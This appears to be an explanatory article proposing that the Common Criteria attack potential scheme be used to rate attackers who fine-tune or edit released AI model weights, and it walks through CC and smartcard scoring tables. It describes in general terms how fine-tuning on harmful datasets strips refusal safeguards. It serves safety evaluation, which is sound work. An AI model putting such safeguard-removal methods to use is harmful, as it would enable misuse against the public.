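# Rating attackers who modify released AI models with the Common Criteria attack potential scheme

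## Released model weights and the attacker that a safety claim assumes

Attack potential measures the effort needed to attack a product. Laboratories that test IT products under Common Criteria, the international standard for security evaluation, use it to decide how much a weakness matters. A flaw that takes a specialist team six months to exploit counts for less than one that an amateur can exploit in an afternoon. Developers who publish AI models for anyone to download now face a similar judgement, because anyone who downloads a model can change it. A claim that such a model is safe is therefore partly a claim about how hard it would be to make it unsafe.

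### What publishing the weights gives up

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that calculates with them. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware. Some developers keep the file on their servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Others publish it, which makes the model open-weight. Hadley (2026), who directs a benchmark programme on AI and terrorism, describes such a model as a downloadable file that "cannot be recalled".

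Publishing a model's weights has benefits. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with letting outsiders do safety research on a system close to the best available. But the developer loses most of the usual ways of controlling misuse.

Safety filters are the first protection lost when a model's weights are released. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model plus an interface, safety filters and a deployment setting. On a hosted service, separate software can check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the rest of the system, including any filter the developer ships with the weights.

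Releasing a model's weights also limits the developer's ability to monitor its use. A company that runs its own model can ask customers who they are, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but it receives no data from a copy on a stranger's computer. It can't recall that copy either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the update was excessively flattering and sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month.

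Access to a model ranges from internal use only, through paid interfaces, to full release of weights, data and code. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the important boundary at public download, because the developer can no longer correct a mistake after that. The developer's assessment of misuse therefore has to be accurate enough on the day of release.

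### What a modifier can do with the file

The most common change is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. At each step, the training program runs a small batch of examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Businesses routinely fine-tune general models for specific tasks.

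A model also learns to refuse harmful requests in training, and this behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else it learned, so more training can overwrite it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of how defences against malicious fine-tuning wear away, uses a typical set-up. The researchers trained models to reproduce the harmful answers in 9,000 harmful exchanges from the BeaverTails dataset, with no harmless data mixed in. They ran 96 such attacks of 3,375 steps each.

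A modifier can also skip the training and edit the weights directly, or alter the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs. Casper and colleagues cite work in which even well-meant fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour. They also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards, and report that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. The practice is established, so an attacker may be able to download a model that somebody else has already modified.

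They conclude that a modifier can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can at most make the process onerous. This leaves open how onerous the process is, and for which modifiers.

### Two claims, and the budget each one needs

Developers who publish weights can make two different claims about misuse. A safeguard-removal claim is about how much work it takes to make the model stop refusing harmful requests. An inability claim is that the model cannot give serious help with a stated harm, such as making a nerve agent, even after a modifier has spent all of a stated budget. A model can do badly on the first and well on the second. If the developer kept the relevant chemistry out of the training data, a modifier might remove the refusals in an hour and still get no useful help.

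The evidence for inability is mixed. Models pick up most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which they process trillions of words or word fragments, and developers find that knowledge hard to remove later. Keeping it out of the training data therefore looks promising. Casper and colleagues read the experiments as showing that filtering out whole fields of science gives fairly durable protection, while filtering aimed at simple tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, does not. One team's filter used less than 1% as much compute as the training that followed, though it threw away many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Whether a given inability claim holds seems to depend a lot on how the developer filtered the data.

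The two claims also differ in the data and expertise an attacker needs. Removing refusals takes examples of a model complying, which are easy to write or download, so data and expertise may hardly matter. They may decide whether an attacker can defeat an inability claim, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. That takes a dataset from the field and probably a person who can tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one.

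Both claims are incomplete until the developer states an attacker budget, meaning the compute, data, skill, time and money that the claim assumes the modifier has. Enough fine-tuning always removes safeguards, so a claim that they resist removal can hold only up to some budget. The same is true of a claim that the model lacks a capability, because a modifier with unlimited data and compute could keep training until they had in effect built a new model.

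One developer might claim that its model "resists fine-tuning". Another might claim that its model "resists 500 steps of fine-tuning on one GPU by a graduate student" (a GPU is the type of chip used to train models). The first claim is either false or empty, and a reader can't tell which. The second is more useful because a graduate student can run the 500 steps on one GPU and check whether it is true. It still doesn't specify the training data, the number of attempts or what counts as success, but a reader can see that these are missing.

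A third developer, also invented, has a model that resists an experienced engineer with $300 of rented computing. We can't say whether this model is harder to modify than the one in the graduate student example, because neither attacker's budget includes all of the other's. The engineer has more skill and possibly more compute, but the data is unspecified.

Let $c(a)$ be the effort an attack $a$ requires, and fix an outcome that counts as success. A model resists attacks up to a limit $B$ if every successful attack has $c(a) > B$. This definition works only if effort is a single quantity. Compute, data and skill are separate quantities, so somebody has to decide how many GPU-hours are equivalent to a year of experience.

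Testing is also inherently limited because a failed attack doesn't rule out others that would succeed. A successful attack shows only the most effort an attacker would need, since easier attacks may exist. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The resistance that can honestly be claimed therefore depends on how hard and how cleverly the testers searched for attacks.

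### How Common Criteria handles the same problem

Buyers of firewalls, smartcards and operating systems faced this problem long before AI developers did. A government agency can't practically audit the insides of every router it buys, so it relies on certification. Common Criteria, which ISO also publishes as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international framework for such certification. It grew out of separate Canadian, American and European criteria (*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*, 2022). The vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the product using a companion manual called the Common Evaluation Methodology. A national body then reviews the laboratory's work before a certificate is issued.

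Countries in a recognition arrangement accept each other's certificates. The official Common Criteria portal lists 36 members, up from 31 in March 2021. Half issue certificates and half only accept them. Patel (2026), a former evaluator, notes in *SoK*, a survey of how evaluations fail, that certification controls which products US agencies may buy for national security systems, and that an evaluation routinely takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

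A laboratory evaluates a product or part of a product, called the target of evaluation. The vendor sets the target's boundary in a document called the security target, which also lists the threats, the assumptions and the security functions the target provides. The current edition, Common Criteria (2022), allows a target to be a whole network, one application or a single component of a chip, and warns vendors not to present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. Anything outside the boundary belongs to the operational environment, which the evaluators assume to be in order and do not test.

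According to Patel, a certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. It doesn't mean that the product has no vulnerabilities, and it doesn't cover the next software update. In *Certified products*, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security insists that a certificate always come with a certification report and the security target, because a buyer who skips those documents doesn't know what the laboratory checked. In *Common Criteria*, the agency tells buyers not to treat certification as their only measure of risk.

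Evaluators needed a measure of attacker effort because, given enough time and equipment, somebody can probably break any product. The standard defines a residual vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker cannot exploit in the expected operating environment, but that one with greater attack potential than expected could. Whether a flaw fails the product or counts as residual therefore depends on how much attack potential is expected, and two laboratories can only agree on the result if they measure effort in the same way. The standard's stated purpose is to make independent evaluations comparable.

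Evaluators score each attack on five factors (elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment) and compare the total with the level that the product has to withstand. According to *AVA_VAN in Practice* (International Common Criteria Conference, 2026), the upper levels of vulnerability assessment call for penetration testing against attackers of enhanced-basic, moderate and high attack potential.

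These ratings have sometimes missed attacks. Evaluators had certified some chips as resistant to attackers of high potential before cryptographers found ROCA, a flaw in how the chips generated encryption keys. Researchers also defeated a certified terminal for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. Patel concludes that nobody had thought of such a cheap attack. An effort score covers only the attacks that the evaluators considered.

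AI models also fit badly into the certification process as a whole. Patel points out that a Common Criteria requirement is normally a list that a tester can check item by item, such as the encryption methods a device supports, but a trained model's behaviour is a learned function with no such list. ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026) adds that under the standard, the same input is expected to give the same output, which is often not the case with language models.

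Released weights also fit Common Criteria certification poorly because their vendor can't rely on the environment for protection. A vendor of ordinary products can assume, for instance, that the product runs in a locked server room. Published weights run on the modifier's own computer, so every protection has to be in the file that the modifier changes. These mismatches don't rule out using the effort measure without the rest of the certification process.

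### Whether anyone already rates modifiers this way

A measure like attack potential might make a developer's assumptions about an attacker's compute, data and skill explicit and comparable from one release to the next. As of October 2026, no published scheme appears to do this for people who modify released weights, though several related efforts include parts of such a scheme.

Some papers put attacks on one scale but deal with prompts, which leave the model unchanged. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by the dollars an attacker needs to find a reusable jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. It assumes that, to save money, the attacker tries each candidate on eight samples and runs a full test only if at least half succeed. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the total computing operations used by the target model, any helper model that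 proposes prompts, and the judge that grades the answers. Either unit gives a clear ranking, but neither accounts for skill or for data that money can't readily buy.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) is closer in spirit. Distillation here means training a copy of a model on the answers that the original gives through its public interface, and the paper argues that a defence has meaning only relative to a concrete attacker. It describes that attacker by a query budget, a data budget and a profile of what the interface reveals. It does not count computation on the attacker's own machines. That simplification is sensible for distillation but wrong for released weights, because someone who already has the file needs no queries and much of the effort is local computation.

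Others combine several factors, though for different attacks. *RMF* (2024), which focuses on backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), computes an "attacker's effort" from time, computing resources and number of steps, and tries out the measure with two attacks on a single neural network. *FRAME* (2025) maps attacks on machine-learning systems to what the attacker must have, such as access to the training data or knowledge of the model. Zhang's taxonomy is designed for open-weight releases and sorts attackers into tiers on six attributes, including technical sophistication, finances and time horizon. A developer can use it to describe the attacker a test assumed, but it provides no way to score the attack that the test found.

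Even carefully reported attacks can be hard to compare. *A Few Steps Further* reports its attacks in training steps and gives no total in GPU-hours, because the recorded times left out part of the work. A reader would have to guess the conversion to compare its results with a claim stated in dollars.

The Common Criteria community has started to address AI. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) outlines a proposal for evaluating the cybersecurity of AI systems under the standard. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the announcement of a conference talk given on 1 October, describes a more closely related project, ISO/IEC 25959, "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology", which was approved in 2025 with the support of eight national standards bodies. The project's title covers deep learning generally and doesn't mention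 changes to released weights, and project approval comes well before publication of a standard. Until a standards body adopts a scale for attackers who modify released models, any point values for them are illustrative and open to argument from whoever has to use them.

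## How Common Criteria calculates attack potential

Evaluators look up the points for the five factors in Annex B of the Common Evaluation Methodology (Common Criteria, *CEM:2022*, 2022) and add them up. The annex in effect sets how much time, skill and inside knowledge count relative to one another.

Laboratories use this method whenever they need to calculate attack potential, unless the national body that oversees them requires a different one. ISO also publishes the manual as ISO/IEC 18045 and released a new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May. Its contents list marks Annex B as normative (binding), while the 2022 edition marks it as informative (guidance). The foreword lists revised terminology and work units (the individual steps an evaluator carries out) among the main changes and doesn't mention the scoring tables. The points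 below come from the 2022 edition.

### The five factors

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker takes to notice that a weakness may exist, develop a way to attack it and carry out the attack. The evaluator estimates it for the worst case, which probably means the worst case for the defender. The annex doesn't specify whose worst case it means, but its worked example assumes that a user has picked the shortest code the system accepts.

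Expertise covers general knowledge of the technology and of ways to attack it. A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient person is familiar with the security behaviour of this type of product. An expert also knows the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, the classic attacks, and the tools and techniques for devising new ones. The evaluator normally takes the highest level that any step of the attack needs. A fourth level, multiple experts, applies to attacks whose separate steps need experts from strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation. A team of two cryptographers therefore rates as expert, and a team of proficient people rates as proficient.

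Knowledge of the target means knowledge of the particular product under attack. Public knowledge is what anyone can find. Restricted knowledge is what the developer shares with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive knowledge stays within specified teams at the developer, and critical knowledge stays with a few individuals under very tight control. An attack that draws on several of these gets the points for the most closely guarded one. The same kind of document can rate differently from one product to the next. The design of an open-source product is public or at most restricted, while another vendor's source code may be sensitive or critical.

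Window of opportunity measures how much access to the product the attack needs, because long access gives the defender more chances to notice. Some attacks, especially on hardware, tend to destroy the product, so the evaluator counts how many copies the attacker needs. Access is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, and "moderate" if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred. It is "difficult" if the attack needs at least a month or at least a hundred copies. Access is "unlimited" and adds no points if the attacker runs no risk of detection and has no trouble getting enough copies.

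If the window is too short for the attack, the evaluator enters "none", which rules the attack out. For example, an attack that takes two weeks can't work on a system that changes its encryption key every week, however few points its other factors would give it. An evaluator can also enter "none" for a server room where regular patrols would catch the intruder, but not for a product that an attacker can reach over a network.

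Equipment is the hardware and software the attacker needs. Standard equipment is readily available, such as a debugger that comes with the operating system or a simple attack script from the internet. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire. Common Criteria's examples are tools for analysing a chip's power use, hundreds of PCs linked over the internet, and more extensive attack programs that have to be written. Bespoke equipment is very expensive, specially made, or so specialised that its suppliers control who gets it. An attack also counts as bespoke if its separate steps need clearly different sets of specialised equipment. If the steps need different types of bespoke equipment, the attack is rated at a separate level.

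| Factor | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day | 0 |
| | Up to one week | 1 |
| | Up to two weeks | 2 |
| | Up to one month | 4 |
| | Up to two months | 7 |
| | Up to three months | 10 |
| | Up to four months | 13 |
| | Up to five months | 15 |
| | Up to six months | 17 |
| | More than six months | 19 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 |
| | Proficient | 3 |
| | Expert | 6 |
| | Multiple experts | 8 |
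| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 |
| | Restricted | 3 |
| | Sensitive | 7 |
| | Critical | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access | 0 |
| | Easy | 1 |
| | Moderate | 4 |
| | Difficult | 10 |
| | None | Attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| | Specialised | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 7 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 9 |

An expert who needs a week scores 7 points (6 for expertise and 1 for time), and so does a layman who needs two months. Specialised equipment adds 4 points, the same as a month of work. These equivalences are a matter of judgement. The annex warns that nobody has proved the values mathematically and that some technologies may need different ones.

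Each factor also has a maximum score. An attack that takes more than six months gets 19 points for time, whether it takes seven months or seven years. A layman with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access can therefore never score above 19, one point below the High band.

### Rules for scoring an attack

The factors can partly substitute for one another. Somebody with more skill or better equipment usually needs less time, so there may be several ways to exploit the same weakness. The evaluator uses the one with the lowest score. If an expert with ordinary software can exploit a flaw in a week, while a proficient person would need a month and specialised equipment, the expert's route scores 7 points and the proficient person's scores 11, so the evaluator records 7.

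The annex applies this rule to the exploitation phase, when someone repeats an attack that has already been worked out, but its table combines identification and exploitation in one score. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, notes this in a presentation and contrasts it with the smartcard method, which rates the two phases separately.

Expertise and equipment usually go together, because a person who doesn't understand an attack can't do much with specialized equipment. But Common Criteria notes that a person with little expertise can use a simple attack tool effectively once somebody has built it and put it on the internet. The same applies when somebody uploads an AI model with its safeguards already removed.

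Evaluators can choose a number between the values in the table when an estimate falls near the boundary between two levels. An attack that uses up twenty copies of a product is only just past the limit for easy access, so it might get 2 or 3 points for window of opportunity instead of 4. If the developer made some changes to a publicly available design, knowledge of the modified design could score between 0 and 3, depending on how much the changes matter.

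The table has no row for motivation, although the annex describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. An attacker's motivation could in principle indicate how likely an attack is, how much the target is worth, or how much skill and money the attacker will commit. All three are hard to quantify. Except at the extremes, nobody can derive the probability of an attack from a description of motives, and the value of an asset depends largely on who owns it.

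The attacker's motivation matters when the vendor decides whether to pay for an evaluation and how strong an attacker the product should resist. A vendor who expects determined attackers should assume that they will acquire the expertise and equipment they need. Motivation doesn't change the score that the evaluator later gives a particular attack.

The calculation also doesn't account for luck, so an evaluator can justify a different rating from the one the points give if an attack depends on an unlikely event. Evaluators have to consider weaknesses in combination, because exploiting one may make another easier to exploit. A product with several flaws that each score highly may therefore deserve a lower rating overall.

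### From points to a pass or a fail

Each total falls into one of five bands, and the band determines which levels of vulnerability assessment the product can still meet. These levels run from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 (AVA_VAN is the standard's code for vulnerability analysis).

| Points of a successful attack | Attack potential needed | Levels the product still meets | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
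| 0–9 | Basic | None | All five |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five | None |

The levels differ in the assumed attacker and in how thoroughly the evaluator must search for weaknesses. Most vendors meet them as part of an evaluation assurance level (EAL), one of seven ready-made packages of requirements. The packages in the last column come from the summary in the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025).

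| Level | Product must resist attackers of | Weaknesses that may remain need | How the evaluator searches | Package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic potential | Enhanced-Basic | Survey of public information | EAL1 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic potential | Enhanced-Basic | Unstructured analysis | EAL2, EAL3 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic potential | Moderate | Focused analysis | EAL4 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate potential | High | Methodical analysis | EAL5 |
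| AVA_VAN.5 | High potential | Beyond High | Methodical analysis | EAL6, EAL7 |

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 assume the same attacker. At AVA_VAN.1 the evaluator only looks for weaknesses that are already public, while at AVA_VAN.2 they also examine the product's documents, using their experience of similar products and a list of generic weaknesses. In a focused analysis, the evaluator follows up concerns that arose while reviewing those documents, such as an interface that looks too complicated. In a methodical analysis, they decide in advance which evidence to examine and how. Below AVA_VAN.3, security mailing lists and regular vulnerability bulletins are enough for the search of public information, but from AVA_VAN.3 upwards it should also include conference papers and university theses.

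The evaluator begins by listing possible attack scenarios for the product in the setting where customers will use it. The annex suggests considering bypass of the security functions, tampering with them, guessing passwords or other secrets, monitoring signals such as power consumption, and misuse caused by bad instructions or settings. The evaluator then estimates each scenario's score on paper and, where necessary, runs penetration tests to confirm or disprove the estimate. This separates the attacks that succeeded from those that testing has shown to fail.

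Only successful attacks count towards the verdict, so evaluators don't compare a failed attack with the bands, however low its score. They must calculate a score for any weakness they find they can exploit, but not for every potential weakness, since it's sometimes obvious whether an attack is within the assumed attacker's reach.

Deciding whether an attack succeeded can take judgement. If an experiment recovers a few bits of a secret key, the evaluator has to consider how an attacker would get the rest, perhaps by further measurement or by trying every remaining possibility. Evaluators can stop before completing an attack if it would clearly work in practice, and they often estimate the effort of exploitation instead of carrying it out. They record the estimate and their reasons in the technical report. Sometimes they can show convincingly that an attack works only by carrying it out in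 full, and they then rate it on the resources it took.

Write $s(a)$ for the points of an attack $a$ and $L$ for the top of the highest band that the product must resist. The product passes if

$$s(a) > L \quad \text{for every successful attack } a,$$

where $L$ is 9 for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, 13 for AVA_VAN.3, 19 for AVA_VAN.4 and 24 for AVA_VAN.5. This is the definition of a model's resistance from the previous section, with points as the unit of effort. One successful attack at or below the limit is enough to fail the product, so the cheapest successful path decides the result.

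In the manual's example, a vendor claims AVA_VAN.5 for a product, but an attack worth 21 points succeeds against it. The manual doesn't break down the total, but the attacker could be an expert (6) who works for two months (7) with specialised equipment (4). They would also need documents that the vendor shares only under a non-disclosure agreement (3) and less than a day of access to the product (1). A total of 21 puts the attack in the High band.

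The product fails AVA_VAN.5 even though only an attacker of High potential could carry out the attack. AVA_VAN.5 requires a product to resist attackers of High potential, so it must withstand every attack worth up to 24 points. This product has shown resistance only to attackers of Moderate potential, so it could still meet AVA_VAN.4.

If the same attack took four months, it would score 27 and the product would pass AVA_VAN.5. If somebody instead posted the confidential documents on the internet, the score would drop to 18 and the product would fail AVA_VAN.4 as well.

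If the vendor had claimed only AVA_VAN.4, the 21-point attack would count as a residual vulnerability. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), guidance from the Swedish certification body CSEC, requires evaluators to report only the residual vulnerabilities one band above the attack potential the product must resist. In an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation, they must report weaknesses that need Enhanced-Basic potential but can leave out those that need Moderate. CSEC reasons that evaluators typically won't recognise weaknesses that need very high attack potential. A buyer therefore can't conclude from a short list of residual vulnerabilities that few exist.

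### Describing an attacker and rating an attack

Vendors use the same scale before testing starts, when they write a security target in which they have to state which attackers the product must resist. They can describe these attackers as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High, or specify individual factors, for example experts with access to specialised equipment. They base this description on a risk assessment, which the standard leaves to them.

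An author can derive the AVA_VAN level from the points by listing the attacks that must not succeed, scoring each one and taking the highest total. Suppose a firewall vendor is worried about two attackers who have specialised equipment, unlimited access to the product and only public information. One is a proficient technician who spends a month on the attack, and the other is an expert who spends two months. The technician's attack scores 11 points and the expert's scores 17. The higher total is in the Moderate band, so the vendor has to choose AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

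A vendor that chooses AVA_VAN.4 commits to a product that withstands every attack worth up to 19 points, including kinds of attack the vendor never considered. An attack by a layman who spends a year on the product with free software falls within that limit.

The author takes the highest score among attacks that must fail, and the evaluator looks for the lowest score among attacks that succeed. The product passes only if the evaluator's score is in a higher band than the one the author chose. The two should be kept separate for AI models too. A developer's claim that a model resists a graduate student with one GPU describes an attacker, so it shouldn't be confused with a tester's measurement of an attack, such as a report that removing the model's refusals took two days and a public dataset.

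### The pass-number example

The annex ends with a worked example of a simple attack, guessing a pass number. Users log in to a network from terminals in many locations. Nobody effectively controls who uses the terminals or for how long. Each user chooses a pass number of four to six digits. The system rejects repeated digits and consecutive sequences such as 7, 6, 5, 4, 3.

The evaluator assumes the worst case, that the user has chosen only four digits. With no repeated digits, the number of possibilities is

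$$10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 = 5040.$$

There are seven rising sequences, from 0123 to 6789, and seven falling ones. Without them, 5,026 pass numbers remain. On average, an attacker has to try half of these, or 2,513, to find the right one.

A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong attempt, but the count goes back to zero after five minutes. A patient attacker can therefore enter five numbers every five minutes without ever triggering the lock, which makes 60 attempts an hour. The average attack takes

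$$\frac{2513}{60} \approx 42 \text{ hours}.$$

This is the average time. Trying all 5,026 numbers would take about 84 hours, but both times fall between one day and one week, so they get the same points. These times assume a single terminal. If each terminal counts wrong attempts separately, an attacker who uses two at once needs about 21 hours on average, and the points for time drop from 1 to 0.

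The manual gives 1 point in total to an attack by a layman with standard equipment, no knowledge of the product and easy access to it, and calls the attack too weak to rate because it is below Basic. Under the manual's own tables, the total should be 2, because an attack of 42 hours gets 1 point for time and easy access gets another. The Basic band also starts at 0, so no total can be below it.

The total of 1 makes sense if the example uses "easy access" loosely to mean unlimited access, which scores 0 and fits the description of the terminals. On the strictest reading, easy access means less than a day, and this attack needs 42 hours at a terminal. Access would then be moderate, which scores 4 and brings the total to 5.

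The remark about falling below Basic may be left over from a scale with an unrated band at the bottom. The smartcard scale has such a band, from 0 to 15 points according to GlobalPlatform. Evaluators have to apply the latest errata, according to Common Criteria's *Publications* page, but these don't settle the matter. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's October 2025 version corrects only cross-references in Annex B and leaves the tables and the example unchanged.

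Totals of 1, 2 and 5 are all in the Basic band, so the four-digit pass number fails every AVA_VAN level on any of these readings. With longer numbers, the choice of reading could decide the outcome. If the system required six digits, the same arithmetic would give 151,190 possibilities and an average attack time of about 52 days, which scores 7 points. An evaluator who treats access to the terminals as unlimited would add no points for access, and the product would fail every level with a total of 7. An evaluator who counts 52 days at a terminal as difficult access would add 10 points, and the total of 17 would meet AVA_VAN.3.

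## How evaluators adapted the table to smartcards and other products

The general table gives a month's work or an expert's skill a fixed number of points, whatever the product. Smartcard makers and the laboratories that test their cards wanted a more specific table, and they had one by July 2002, according to a revision history from Common Criteria (2013).

In *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, Merle explains why evaluators adapted the table. He was technical manager of a French test laboratory and spoke for ISCI, an informal group of chip makers, card vendors, software developers, laboratories and certification bodies. Smartcards, such as bank cards, exist to protect secrets, so researchers work hard at attacking them and the best attacks change quickly. Powerful attacks aren't always expensive. Cards certified at the highest level had to resist the known attacks, so the group wanted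 the points to keep up with the state of the art.

The EU's certification scheme now uses a version of this table. The current text is Version 2 of *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), dated February 2025, from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Its download page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists the final text of Version 2, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that applies.

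### Finding an attack and repeating it

The biggest change is that evaluators score each attack in two phases and add the results. Identification is the work of creating the attack and showing that it succeeds against the product, and it produces a script of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the work of a different attacker who follows the script to attack another copy of the product. ENISA separates the two because card issuers need to know how much effort the first demonstration takes and how much the attack takes once the script is on the internet.

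| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (by extrapolation only) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
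| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical (need-to-know teams) | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (a few individuals) | 9 | Not practical |
| Samples needed | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed | 0 | – |
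| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

Time adds more points in exploitation than in identification. Three weeks of work add 3 points if they are needed to find the attack and 6 if every later attacker has to repeat them. Exploitation gets no points if the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, because the script then contains the key.

The evaluator assumes that the first attacker shares everything with the next. ENISA calls this the worst case and concedes that rival criminal organisations may not share an attack that earns them money.

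A laboratory may also invent a technique on one product and reuse it on others. The time and skill spent inventing it count only until a date that the certification body sets. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which ENISA based Version 2, calls the attack "mature" from then on.

ENISA also defines the levels more precisely than the general manual does. A proficient attacker can follow a detailed procedure and adjust its settings, while an expert can adapt a technique to a new target or invent one. The evaluator must rate the attack as if an outsider had carried it out, so a laboratory's private procedures don't lower the score. The equipment level depends mainly on purchase price. Equipment is standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. The list of standard equipment includes a high-end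 GPU card.

The samples factor replaces the window of opportunity. Somebody who has bought a card can study it at home for as long as they like, so access time hardly limits them. ENISA keeps only the count of copies, which rises if an attack destroys cards or works on only some of them. Beyond a certain number the attack isn't practical. If the manufacturer plans to build $n$ cards, the limit for identification is the smaller of 2,000 and

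$$\frac{n}{1 + (\log_{10} n)^2},$$

rounded down. For exploitation the limit is the smaller of 500 and the same expression with a cube in place of the square. With 20,000 cards, the limits are 1,025 and 248.

### Higher thresholds and a worked rating

Adding two phases produces larger totals, so the smartcard thresholds are higher. A product counts as resisting an attacker if every successful attack on it scores at least the value listed for that attacker in the table below. The last column is for hardware devices with security boxes, such as payment terminals.

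| Strongest attacker the product resists | General table | Smartcards | Security boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 14 | 21 | 16 |
| Moderate | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| High | 25 | 31 | 35 |

A smartcard therefore resists attackers of High potential only if every successful attack scores 31 or more. In Merle's slides, which predate the separate Enhanced-Basic band, the threshold for High was already 31.

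ENISA works through a hypothetical laser attack. The attacker fires the laser at the chip at the right moment to make it skip a check, such as the one that verifies the user's identity. The chip has a simple package or none, so reaching it takes little effort.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 |
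| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | Not needed: 0 | – |
| Total | 8 | 10 |

The sum is 18, so the chip resists only Basic attackers. In the general table, the same attack would get 3 points for a proficient attacker, 4 for specialised equipment and 4 for time, or 7 for time if the two phases together take more than a month. A total of 11 would also mean resistance to only Basic attackers, while 14 would mean resistance to Enhanced-Basic ones. So for this attack, the smartcard table is at least as strict as the general one, even though its totals are larger.

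ENISA then rates the same chip in packages that are harder to remove. If the vendor includes the package in the target of evaluation, the evaluator adds points to the samples factor for the difficulty of removing it. A package whose removal carries a high risk of ruining the chip adds 1 point in identification and 2 in exploitation, for a total of 21. One that takes several experts and rare tools to remove adds 2 and 4, for a total of 24. Both totals mean the chip now resists Enhanced-Basic attackers, and the second is one point short of the Moderate level.

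### Open samples

Evaluators have limited time, and ENISA expects testing a new chip at the highest level to take about three person-months. To save time, the developer can give them open samples, which are copies on which they can run any test software or bypass some of the protections. The developer can also supply samples with known keys, so that the evaluator can check at once whether an attack has recovered part of the key. An evaluator searching for a weak spot with a laser might destroy hundreds of ordinary chips, but can find the spot quickly on an open sample and then return to the real product.

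A real attacker would need such a sample too, and might get one by theft or with an insider's help. The points count only in identification and depend on how closely the developer guards the samples. Sensitive samples now add 5 points and critical ones 9, up from 4 and 6 when Merle presented the factor.

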